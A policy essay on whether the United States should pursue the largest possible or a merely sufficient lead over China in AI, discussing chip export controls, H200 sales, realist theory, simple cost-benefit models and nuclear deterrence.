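# A sufficient lead in AI instead of the largest possible one

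## What the United States has said it wants from its AI lead

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe their position by how far ahead or behind they are, measured in months, scores on capability tests or computing power. A government with a lead can set a maximal-lead goal, under which a larger lead is always better, or a sufficiency goal, under which it seeks only a lead adequate for a stated purpose, such as security, time to make AI safe or a strong negotiating position. Since 2022, American officials have mostly talked about a maximal lead. Before that, their goal was closer to sufficiency, at least for advanced chips, and their recent decisions about which chips China may buy look in some ways like a return to it.

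### Models, compute and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer feeds it a vast amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months, and the developer needs more chips to run the finished model for users. Compute is the computing power used for both training and running models.

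Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and the weaker H20. Blackwell came after Hopper, and Vera Rubin is the newest generation.

People expect a lead in chips to become a lead in models because of scaling laws. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes these as the idea that a model's performance rises at predictable rates as its size, training data and computing power increase. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories believe that the pattern will hold. If it does, the country with more and better chips can train stronger models and run more experiments to develop the next ones. But the pattern may not hold, and compute is only one of the ingredients. A developer that is short of chips can partly catch up by improving its algorithms, or by renting or smuggling hardware.

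Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on whether BIS presumes it will refuse or judges each application on its own facts. Export controls widen a lead by slowing down the rival, while domestic research funding and factories do so by speeding up the leader.

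### The end of the sliding scale

The clearest statement of the maximal goal for chips came on 16 September 2022, when National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan set out the Biden administration's technology strategy at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group in Washington (Sullivan, 2022). He said the government's export controls had previously followed a "sliding scale", on which it was enough to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies.

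A sliding scale, unlike a fixed limit on performance, moves with the frontier. When American firms release a new generation of a product, an older one comes off the restricted list and the rival may buy it. The rival's technology keeps improving but stays about the same distance behind.

Sullivan said that this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips". He was talking about chips. Elsewhere in the speech he called leadership in AI, among other technologies, a national security imperative, but he did not say that the United States must have the largest possible lead in AI models.

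Sullivan's stated reason, that the technologies are foundational, is brief but can be developed into a serious argument. A sliding scale requires officials to know what a rival could do with a product two generations old. They can judge that for a product with a few known uses, but chips are used in drug discovery, weapons design and nearly everything else, and nobody can list beforehand what a given generation will make possible. Officials who can't tell how large a lead is safe have good reason to want a larger one. Sullivan also described a competitor willing to devote nearly limitless resources to overtaking the United States, and a modest lead over such a competitor could disappear quickly.

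Another idea in the speech also favors the largest possible lead. Sullivan said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and he concluded that controls could serve "to impose costs on adversaries" and in time degrade their forces. A government that wants to stay ahead can at least ask whether its lead is large enough, but the aim of wearing down an adversary has no obvious stopping point.

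Two weeks after the speech, another administration official, Chhabra, used its four pillars to explain the government's approach to technology competition at an event (transcript in Brookings, 2022). In October the administration introduced its first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) addressed AI itself. He presented the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks, and he listed the speed of AI's development first among three things that he thought set the technology apart. That speed complicates a sliding scale, because if each generation of hardware allows far more than the one before, the significance of a two-generation gap keeps changing.

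### Dominance

Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI within days of returning to the presidency in January 2025. The order's one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump also directed agencies to identify any actions they had taken under Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that might obstruct this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

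The word "enhance" sets the goal of increasing a dominance the country already has. A sufficiency goal needs both a purpose and the amount of dominance required to achieve it. The sentence gives purposes but no amounts, so an official could not use it to work out whether the country had enough.

The order also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In its preamble, Trump called it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's official web page describes a race to "achieve" dominance, whereas the policy in January had been to sustain it. The difference may only be loose drafting, but it leaves open whether the United States is already dominant.

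The introduction to the plan describes the prizes for winning the race but not where the race ends. Someone who fully accepts the scaling laws could say it ends with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. Segal notes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if those laws hold. If the first country to build it gained an advantage that nobody could later undo, each extra month of lead would reduce the risk of coming second, and it would be strange to turn any of it down. The case for the largest possible lead is strongest on this assumption, and much weaker if AI spreads like an ordinary industrial technology.

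### What China may buy

While this language was in force, the same administration began letting China buy American AI chips. In 2025 it permitted sales of the H20. That December, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

BIS turned the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the terms. BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, a comparable AMD chip and similar processors. Sales to China must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that goes to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips,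 so they are shipped there from Taiwan before going on to China, and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive in the United States. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, defended the rule in January. Financial Express quotes him saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that Trump went further in a Fox News interview in November 2026. He called the chips he had let China have "sort of semi-obsolete" and said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells there too in "two years or three years", when it had something better. This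 policy would be nearly the same as the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared out of date four years earlier.

Washington approved far more chips than China received. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, House committee records show approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, more than 30 per cent of them for firms on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it requested, and Alibaba for 75,000 of roughly 950,000.

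Deliveries started late and stayed small. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A limited number reached China in August, when Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

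The autumn figures are in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a reprint of a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong while Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia had probably not booked most of that stock as sold, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. In mid-November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. Nobody has published a full count, but the company figures suggest that tens of thousands of licensed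 H200s are on the mainland, while Washington had been willing to send hundreds of thousands.

Deliveries were low mostly because of Beijing, so the approvals, rather than the deliveries, indicate how large a gap the American government would accept.

### A margin or an exception

The government has arguably gone back to a fixed gap. China may buy Nvidia's Hopper chips but not Blackwell or Rubin. The H200, a Hopper chip, is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, which matches the old "couple of generations" standard. The president has also publicly described how China would be allowed to buy the next generation.

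No official chose the two-generation gap between the H200 and Nvidia's best chip. When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Blackwell was the best chip Nvidia was selling, and the gap was one generation. It grew to two because Nvidia released Vera Rubin. Trump's offer of Blackwells was a remark in an interview about what he would do "if I were here", and his term ends in January 2029. A count of generations also leaves out quantity. A buyer with enough H200s can make up for much of their weakness by using more electricity and equipment, and the 50 per cent limit is the only term of the rule that concerns quantity.

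There is more evidence for the commercial explanation. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and the government takes a share of the proceeds. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Huang resigned in November 2026, and The Straits Times reports that his resignation helped the AI Overwatch Act, a bill against Blackwell sales that had already reached the final negotiations over the annual defence package. If officials had worked out that two generations was the safe distance, a change of management at Nvidia would not have affected that calculation.

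The word "dominance" can describe both policies because it can mean either a lead in capability or that most of the world's AI runs on American hardware. Selling H200s to China shrinks the capability lead but increases American market share, and Kessler's remark about the technology ecosystem is about market share. So the policy up to the autumn of 2026 seems better described as a commercial exception, sometimes defended in terms of a margin over China.

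In mid-November the government tightened the controls again, this time on rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had apparently been free to rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chips' combined computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026),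 which is unusual for a BIS rule. Another part of the government had been speeding up licences while they worked to close loopholes.

The rental trade supports one of the better practical arguments for seeking the largest possible lead. It made the real gap smaller than the one the law prescribed, and smuggling probably narrowed it further. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If evasion shrinks the gap, a government that aims for two generations will end up with less than two, and should aim higher. The same evidence also supports choosing a gap and enforcing it properly, which the November rule attempts to do for rented compute.

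Trump himself does not seem to have settled on one view. Late that month he told reporters that the United States was "10 years ahead of anybody because of that chip" (Anews, *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete*, 2026). Published estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at months. Trump could have called a ten-year lead enough, but he went on to say that he was concerned and wanted everybody else to be concerned too.

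Sullivan has returned to the subject in *Foreign Affairs*. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) calls for defining success before choosing a strategy. It starts from three disagreements: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower, patchier gains, whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, and whether China is really set on winning at the frontier. The value of a lead depends on the answers. If rivals can copy quickly, a wide lead disappears almost as fast as a narrow one, and spending money to widen it achieves little. If catching up becomes slower and more expensive, an early lead lasts and its size matters more. Anthropic, an American frontier developer, defines success as a lead of 12 to 24 months. The 2025 executive order sets no such number, so Congress and the Commerce Department can look at the same 880,000 approvals and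 disagree about whether the United States gained or lost by them.

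## Floors, margins and ceilings: the possible targets defined

A government needs more than a figure such as Anthropic's 12 to 24 months to decide how to act. A 12-month lead could be the least it will accept, the amount it aims for, or the point at which it stops trying to get further ahead.

### Four goals

L is the lead, measured here in months, and is negative for a country that is behind. A government that wants the largest possible lead always prefers a higher L, however large L already is. It may stop trying to increase L because it runs out of money or chips, but never because L is high enough.

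A government with a fixed margin picks a lead, such as 12 months, and tries to stay near it. It spends money to widen the lead when it is shorter than that. Once the lead passes 12 months, the government stops spending to extend it and can let the rival buy better chips until the lead is back to 12 months. The old sliding scale for chip exports was a margin of this kind.

A floor is the smallest lead, or the largest deficit, that a government judges safe. "Never fall decisively behind" is a floor that may allow a deficit, because a government might think it safe to be six months behind but not eighteen. A floor doesn't specify what the government should aim for above it, so a government that wants the largest possible lead can have one too. It becomes a sufficiency goal only when the government adds that any larger lead is optional.

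A ceiling is the largest lead a government will seek. Governments set one because a larger lead would cost too much or provoke the rival. If a breakthrough carries the lead past the ceiling, the government must stop trying to widen it, but the ceiling doesn't determine whether it should give some of the lead back. A government can combine a floor and a ceiling into a range.

With invented figures, the four goals require the following:

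| Goal | 9 months behind | 3 months ahead | 18 months ahead | 30 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible lead | Catch up | Widen | Widen | Widen |
| Margin of 12 months | Catch up | Widen | Stop paying for more | Stop paying for more |
| Floor at 6 months behind | Catch up | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Ceiling at 24 months | No restriction | May widen | May widen to 24 | Stop widening |

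At three months ahead, the first two governments act the same way, so an observer couldn't tell which goal either held. The United States may be in roughly this position with its models. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that the best Chinese models trail by several months or more. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap at two to three months. If either is right, someone who wants a 12-month margin and someone who wants the largest possible lead can agree on nearly everything Washington should do about its lead in models this year, though they would disagree about what to promise China and when to stop.

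### How a fixed limit becomes a growing lead

Officials can also adopt one goal and end up with another. Suppose the best chip doubles in performance every two years, and each doubling is a new generation. Today the best chip scores 400, and the rival may buy chips that score 100, which are two generations old. The government could write this limit as "two generations behind" or as "nothing above 100". At first, both rules allow the same chips.

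| Year | Best chip | Allowed under "two generations behind" | Allowed under a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 (ratio 4 to 1) | 100 (ratio 4 to 1) |
| 2 | 800 | 200 (ratio 4 to 1) | 100 (ratio 8 to 1) |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 (ratio 4 to 1) | 100 (ratio 16 to 1) |

After ten years the fixed limit would give a ratio of 128 to 1. The lead grows for as long as nobody revises the rule, so a fixed limit can act as a maximal-lead policy even if no official has decided that a larger lead is better.

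Whether a lead is constant also depends on the unit. A target of "two generations behind" keeps the ratio at 4 to 1 and the delay at four years, but the difference in scores grows from 300 points to 1,200. A government could truthfully describe its lead as constant while its rival, measuring the difference in scores, correctly said it was growing.

Both rules cover only the chips that the rival buys. Graylin places China's own chips one to two generations behind the most advanced Western ones. In the example, a rival that could make chips two generations old would have chips scoring 400 by the fourth year, and the real ratio would be 4 to 1 under both rules. The limit on purchases would still matter if the rival couldn't make enough chips of its own. Chan thinks China is in that situation for now, because its factories struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

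### How much power states want

Scholars of international relations were arguing about sufficiency long before AI. Realists, who form one of the main schools, hold that each state must look after its own security because no world government protects states from each other, but they disagree about how much power a state needs to be secure.

Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, compares the two best-known answers. Kenneth Waltz, a defensive realist, thought states seek enough security and then turn to other things, so they "balance power rather than maximize it", as he put it. John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, thinks a great power's ultimate goal is to be a hegemon, the only great power in its system, and that even a hegemon works to stop equals from arising in other regions. Waltz's view fits a floor or a margin, and Mearsheimer's fits the largest possible lead. Some defensive realists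 go further and argue that aggressive bids for power defeat themselves by provoking resistance, which is an argument for a ceiling.

Snyder finds it puzzling that Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree, since they share nearly all their assumptions. Both think that states are rational, want above all to survive, and can't be certain what other states intend. Snyder thinks they disagree because the states in Mearsheimer's theory value security much more than those in Waltz's. He also points out that Mearsheimer is less extreme than he sounds, since the great powers in his theory expand only when the benefits exceed the costs, and otherwise wait for a better moment.

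The theory fits AI imperfectly. Mearsheimer writes mostly about conquest, in which one state gains territory that another loses. A country that widens its lead through research takes nothing from others, although one that uses export controls does withhold something from them. Building AI is more like building weapons, which a state may do for defence but which its neighbours may still find threatening.

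### When there is such a thing as enough

Snyder restates the disagreement between Waltz and Mearsheimer in economic terms. A state should seek more security for as long as the addition is worth more than whatever it gives up to get it. Waltz could say that each addition is worth less than the one before, so the state stops well short of hegemony. Snyder reads Mearsheimer as claiming that further gains require giving up less, or become more valuable, as a state grows stronger.

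A small model with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Let the benefit of a lead of L months be 100(1 − e^(−L/6)), where e is about 2.718. The first month of lead is worth about 15 points and the ninth about 4, and the total never reaches 100. Let each month cost 4 points. The best lead is the one at which a little more benefit exactly equals a little more cost:

(100/6)e^(−L/6) = 4, so L = 6 ln(100/24), or about 8.6 months.

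At that point the country is about 42 points better off than with no lead. At 24 months it is only about 2 points better off, and past 25 months it is worse off.

In this model, higher stakes increase the best lead, but they don't justify the largest possible one, as people often argue they do. Doubling the stakes from 100 points to 200 raises the best lead by only about four months, and multiplying them by ten raises it to about 22 months.

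If benefits compound, the stopping point disappears. Suppose the first month is worth 2 points, each later month is worth 10 per cent more than the last, and every month still costs 4. The lead is then a net loss until about the fourteenth month, and after that each further month adds more than the one before. A modest lead is therefore the worst choice, and the country should either go as far as it can or stay out. Benefits might compound if each AI system helps to build the next, or if the lead ends in a decisive strategic advantage. A stopping point could return if the cost of each month rose faster than its value.

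Nobody knows the true curve, and Herbert Simon studied how people decide in that position. In his Nobel lecture in economics, Simon (1978) described a decision maker who can't calculate the best option because he doesn't know all the options or their consequences. Such a person can set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing, and Snyder borrows the word when he calls Waltz's states "satisficers" and Mearsheimer's "maximizers".

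The 8.6 months above came from maximising, so a limited target need not involve satisficing. Simon allowed for both methods. A planner can find the best answer for a simplified world, as in the model, or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. A satisficing government might estimate that it needs five months to repair its computer networks before a rival has an AI that can break into them. It could then adopt the first affordable policy that secures five months, without having to put a value on a sixth.

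Satisficing has two weaknesses as a way to decide how large a lead over a rival to seek. First, Simon noted that aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. A government that sought a six-month lead and easily got twelve months may come to regard twelve as the minimum. Second, the method ignores the opponent. Simon thought it "virtually impossible" to define a single standard of rationality for contests in which each side tries to outguess the other.

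### Surplus as insurance

Mearsheimer's reply to Waltz is the best general argument for the largest possible lead. As Gowan summarises it in *A Calculus of Power*, a state cannot know what margin over its neighbours is safe, or predict what a rival will be capable of in ten or twenty years. Mearsheimer's great powers therefore want what Snyder describes as a surplus, to cover uncertainty, miscalculation and surprises.

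Leads in AI seem to need more of this cover than most. According to Graylin, estimates of the American lead in models fell from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Graylin takes this as evidence that withholding chips doesn't preserve a lead. The drop also supports the case for a larger margin, because a country that had settled for a six-month lead and then lost the same ten months would now be behind. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, since a follower usually finds it easier to copy than to overtake, but a planner would be foolish to ignore it. Having too small a lead is also a worse mistake than wasting money on too large a one, because the country may not get a chance to correct it.

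All of this justifies some surplus, but only a limited one. If, in the tapering model, there is an even chance of a surprise that wipes out six months of the lead, the best target rises from 8.6 months to 12.3. The extra 3.7 months are worth giving up about 15 points, but a further six months would not be worth the points they required. Mearsheimer could object that nobody knows the odds this calculation assumes, and he would be right about that. But a government that doesn't know the odds still has other uses for its money, chips and engineers, including other kinds of protection, so it has to limit the lead it pursues.

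The rival also reacts, a complication that ordinary insurance doesn't have. Chan argues that two waves of American controls, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, pushed China's chip industry "into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of it. Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up its chipmaking in the longer term. If the rival's response cancels half of every month gained, each month that the country keeps takes 8 points instead of 4. The best lead then drops to 4.4 months, or to 8.1 with the surprise included. The two corrections nearly cancel out, but only because of the figures chosen. If the rival went as far as preventive action, each month kept would take still more points.

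The reaction deserves weight to the extent that American restraint could have avoided it. China has been trying to build a chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it announced plans to lead the world in every major part of the business by 2030. A supporter of the largest possible lead can argue that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington sold it, so restraint would only have made the work easier. Chan doesn't refute this, since he describes the controls as accelerating an existing effort. He also supports keeping them, but wants the government to give most of its attention to other things.

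### A lead in what?

So far L has been a single number. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that one number is not enough. He divides the competition into four domains: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the use of AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one does not guarantee an edge in the others, and he thinks each country will most likely lead in some of them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had earlier counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

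The gaps look very different across domains. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. In models, the gap is a matter of months. Chan reports that developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. The United States is therefore comfortably above a plausible floor in compute, close to one in models and perhaps below one in adoption.

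Someone who wants the largest possible lead in models could answer that models determine who leads in the other domains. If the best models can do research, they may also design better robots and chips, which would extend the lead to those domains. This is a central point of disagreement, and Kahl's word "automatically" leaves room for it. The counter-argument is that factories still have to build what the models design. American firms make some of the best software for robots, but Chan doubts that they can match the scale of China's production.

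A country can't maximise everything at once, because the domains compete for the same resources and a gain in one can mean a loss in another, as with the H200. Machine learning engineers face a similar problem when they can't combine several measures into one score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes their solution, which is to maximise one measure and set thresholds for the others. They might make a program as accurate as possible, provided it runs fast enough and raises few enough false alarms. A government could likewise seek the largest possible lead in models but only a floor in robotics and a fixed margin in chips.

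It would still have to decide which domain gets which goal, and officials tend to favour whatever their own department can measure. Simon saw this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, when two agencies that agreed on the aims of the city's playgrounds kept quarrelling over the budget. The head of public works saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the head of recreation saw it as a place where adults helped children to play. Neither could measure what an extra dollar achieved, so each judged spending by the part of the job he knew. An agency that licenses chips will probably define the lead in generations of chips, even if the lead is meant to protect computer networks or to keep up in robotics.

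## Enough for security

The claim that a country can be safe with a limited lead in AI, or with none, rests on four premises:

1. A gap matters only if it is large enough to endanger the country.
2. Nuclear retaliation and other defences would survive any gap that is likely to open.
3. A country can make itself harder to hurt, and this does some of the work that a lead would otherwise have to do.
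4. A government can tell when it is getting close to the floor, in time to do something about it.

If all four premises are true, a floor is the only target the United States needs. Three recent proposals rely on them to different degrees.

### What the proposals would have a government do

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen ask for the smallest lead. They argue for restraint, a school of foreign policy whose supporters want the United States to avoid wars abroad and believe its nuclear weapons and favourable position will keep it safe. Lonergan and Jensen think a gap with a rival matters only if it undermines American security. Their test is whether a China with powerful AI could threaten the American homeland, and they don't believe it could.

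Lonergan and Jensen propose that the US government invest at home in data, computing power, energy and supply chains, and regulate AI companies lightly. It would rely less on trade restrictions, because China can retaliate. China controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, and in a recent trade dispute it imposed export controls on critical minerals before rolling them back. Lonergan and Jensen would like the United States to lead the world in AI, but they give no figure for the lead, and their argument doesn't depend on one.

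Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, asks for more. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the United States should stay roughly even with its rivals and, in particular, prevent any of them from gaining a significant lead. His proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that countries should threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to attack China's AI programme and ask for the same promise in return. It would spend heavily on intelligence about Chinese progress and on spotting early signs of misuse, and would keep investing in AI "to avoid falling decisively behind". Most of the effort would go into resilience, which for Mazarr includes dispersing data centres, protecting power grids and preparing the public for disasters.

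*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, proposes that the government make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks. The strategy sets no target for the race and is intended neither to win it nor to slow it down.

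Frelinger and Mueller took the name from nuclear strategy, as Mueller explains in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026). In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive one, and leaders in a crisis no longer had to decide everything at once. Frelinger and Mueller want AI policy to give leaders the same kind of time. They set no minimum lead, although a country that fell far behind would presumably struggle to build the countermeasures they recommend.

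So none of the proposals specifies a sufficient lead in months. Mazarr comes closest, but "decisively behind" can't guide a budget until someone decides how far behind that is, which depends heavily on how fast AI improves and what causes the improvement.

### How three months could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The usual account of how AI could provide one dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines (Pimpale, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*). Each machine could then build a better successor until people were far behind. A rival country that started only slightly later could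 fall far behind in the same way.

A lead can stay the same in months and still become much more dangerous. Suppose one country is three months ahead and its rival follows exactly the same path three months later. If the capability of the best AI doubles every 12 months, on some suitable measure, the leader's AI is about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's. Now suppose AI does more and more of the research, so that each doubling takes only 70 per cent as long as the one before. After a little over three years, the leader is still three months ahead, but its AI is nearly eight times as capable as the rival's. If each doubling instead takes 30 per cent longer than the last, because the remaining problems are harder, the leader's AI is only about 11 per cent more capable by then.

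These figures are invented, and the accelerating path can't continue forever because it would reach infinite capability after 40 months. At some point, a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that can't be sped up, must slow it down. A small gap still becomes decisive if the slowdown comes late enough.

Research feedback sustains itself if each doubling takes less time than the last without requiring ever-larger additions of chips and researchers. This is hard to establish from outside a company. A developer may accurately report that AI does a growing share of its research, but the research may be getting harder at the same rate. Progress may also speed up simply because the developer has bought more chips.

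Work published in 2026 doesn't settle the question. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. He reports that even many bullish researchers have become more sceptical that AI will start improving itself faster than people could, and he notes that the race in models has been close. But he is reporting opinions and doesn't measure the feedback itself. A close race so far is also weak evidence, because the accelerating path in the example looks much like the ordinary one for the first year.

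Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment lets one country impose its will on the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already disputed the idea that gradual progress is safe. He argued from historical analogies, which he presented as at best one argument among many. The arithmetic gives him some support, since the accelerating path has no sudden jump but still turns 19 per cent into a factor of eight.

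Mazarr's better reply is that turning an idea into something that works takes time, because scientists must check discoveries and factories must make products. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An AI might have a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train an army to use the drones. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model and its vendor, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. When certification takes that long, a military gains little from a model that is three months ahead.

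The same delay could also justify a larger lead. If China's armed forces can put a new model to use in six months and America's need twelve, the United States must develop models six months earlier just to have equally capable ones in military use. Certifying models faster could bring the same benefit and would probably cost less.

In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what a country would do if it had AGI a year before its rival. It could hack the rival's programmes, threaten air strikes, sell the technology or enjoy the economic growth. Unless it takes one of the aggressive options, the rival gets AGI too when the year ends. Drexel notes that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and gained no lasting dominance from it. Someone who believes in strong feedback would answer that the leader should spend the year getting further ahead, which atomic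 bombs could not help anyone do. So the case for a modest lead depends on feedback being weak, or on a defence that works even if feedback is strong.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

Nuclear weapons are the main candidate for such a defence. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, but would still be too dangerous to invade. A nuclear power that can hit back after an attack, which strategists call having a secure second strike, doesn't have to match its enemy in anything else. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

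On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways an attacker could prevent a second strike. It could destroy all of the victim's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim launched in reply. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and engineers design them to be quiet. An AI system might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker also has to find all of them. Suppose there are ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance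 that at least one escapes is still almost 10 per cent. If the attacker's chance of destroying each one is 95 per cent, that rises to 40 per cent. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

If one new technique finds every submarine equally well, the chances aren't independent and the attacker's odds are better than this. But nobody could test such a technique on the real target before using it. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located all of China's weapons. Fearon thinks no such system could even reliably estimate the chance of success, because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and could happen only once.

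He is equally doubtful about the other routes. Engineers can cut command systems off from outside networks, and crews can carry printed codes. Any damage to communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack. A country that feared missile defences could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that aren't missiles. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

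The opposing view is that this underestimates how much a large lead in AI would change industry. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* describes millions of mouse-sized drones that find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The country ahead in AI could then afford to build what a disarming strike requires, and its rival couldn't build countermeasures quickly enough.

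Suppose one dollar's worth of decoys and jamming cancels out five dollars' worth of sensors and missiles. The defender can keep this up indefinitely. But if AI cuts the attacker's costs to a tenth, the same sensors and missiles cost 50 cents, and the defender has to spend twice as much as the attacker. All of Fearon's countermeasures might still work, but a country behind in AI might not be able to afford enough of them.

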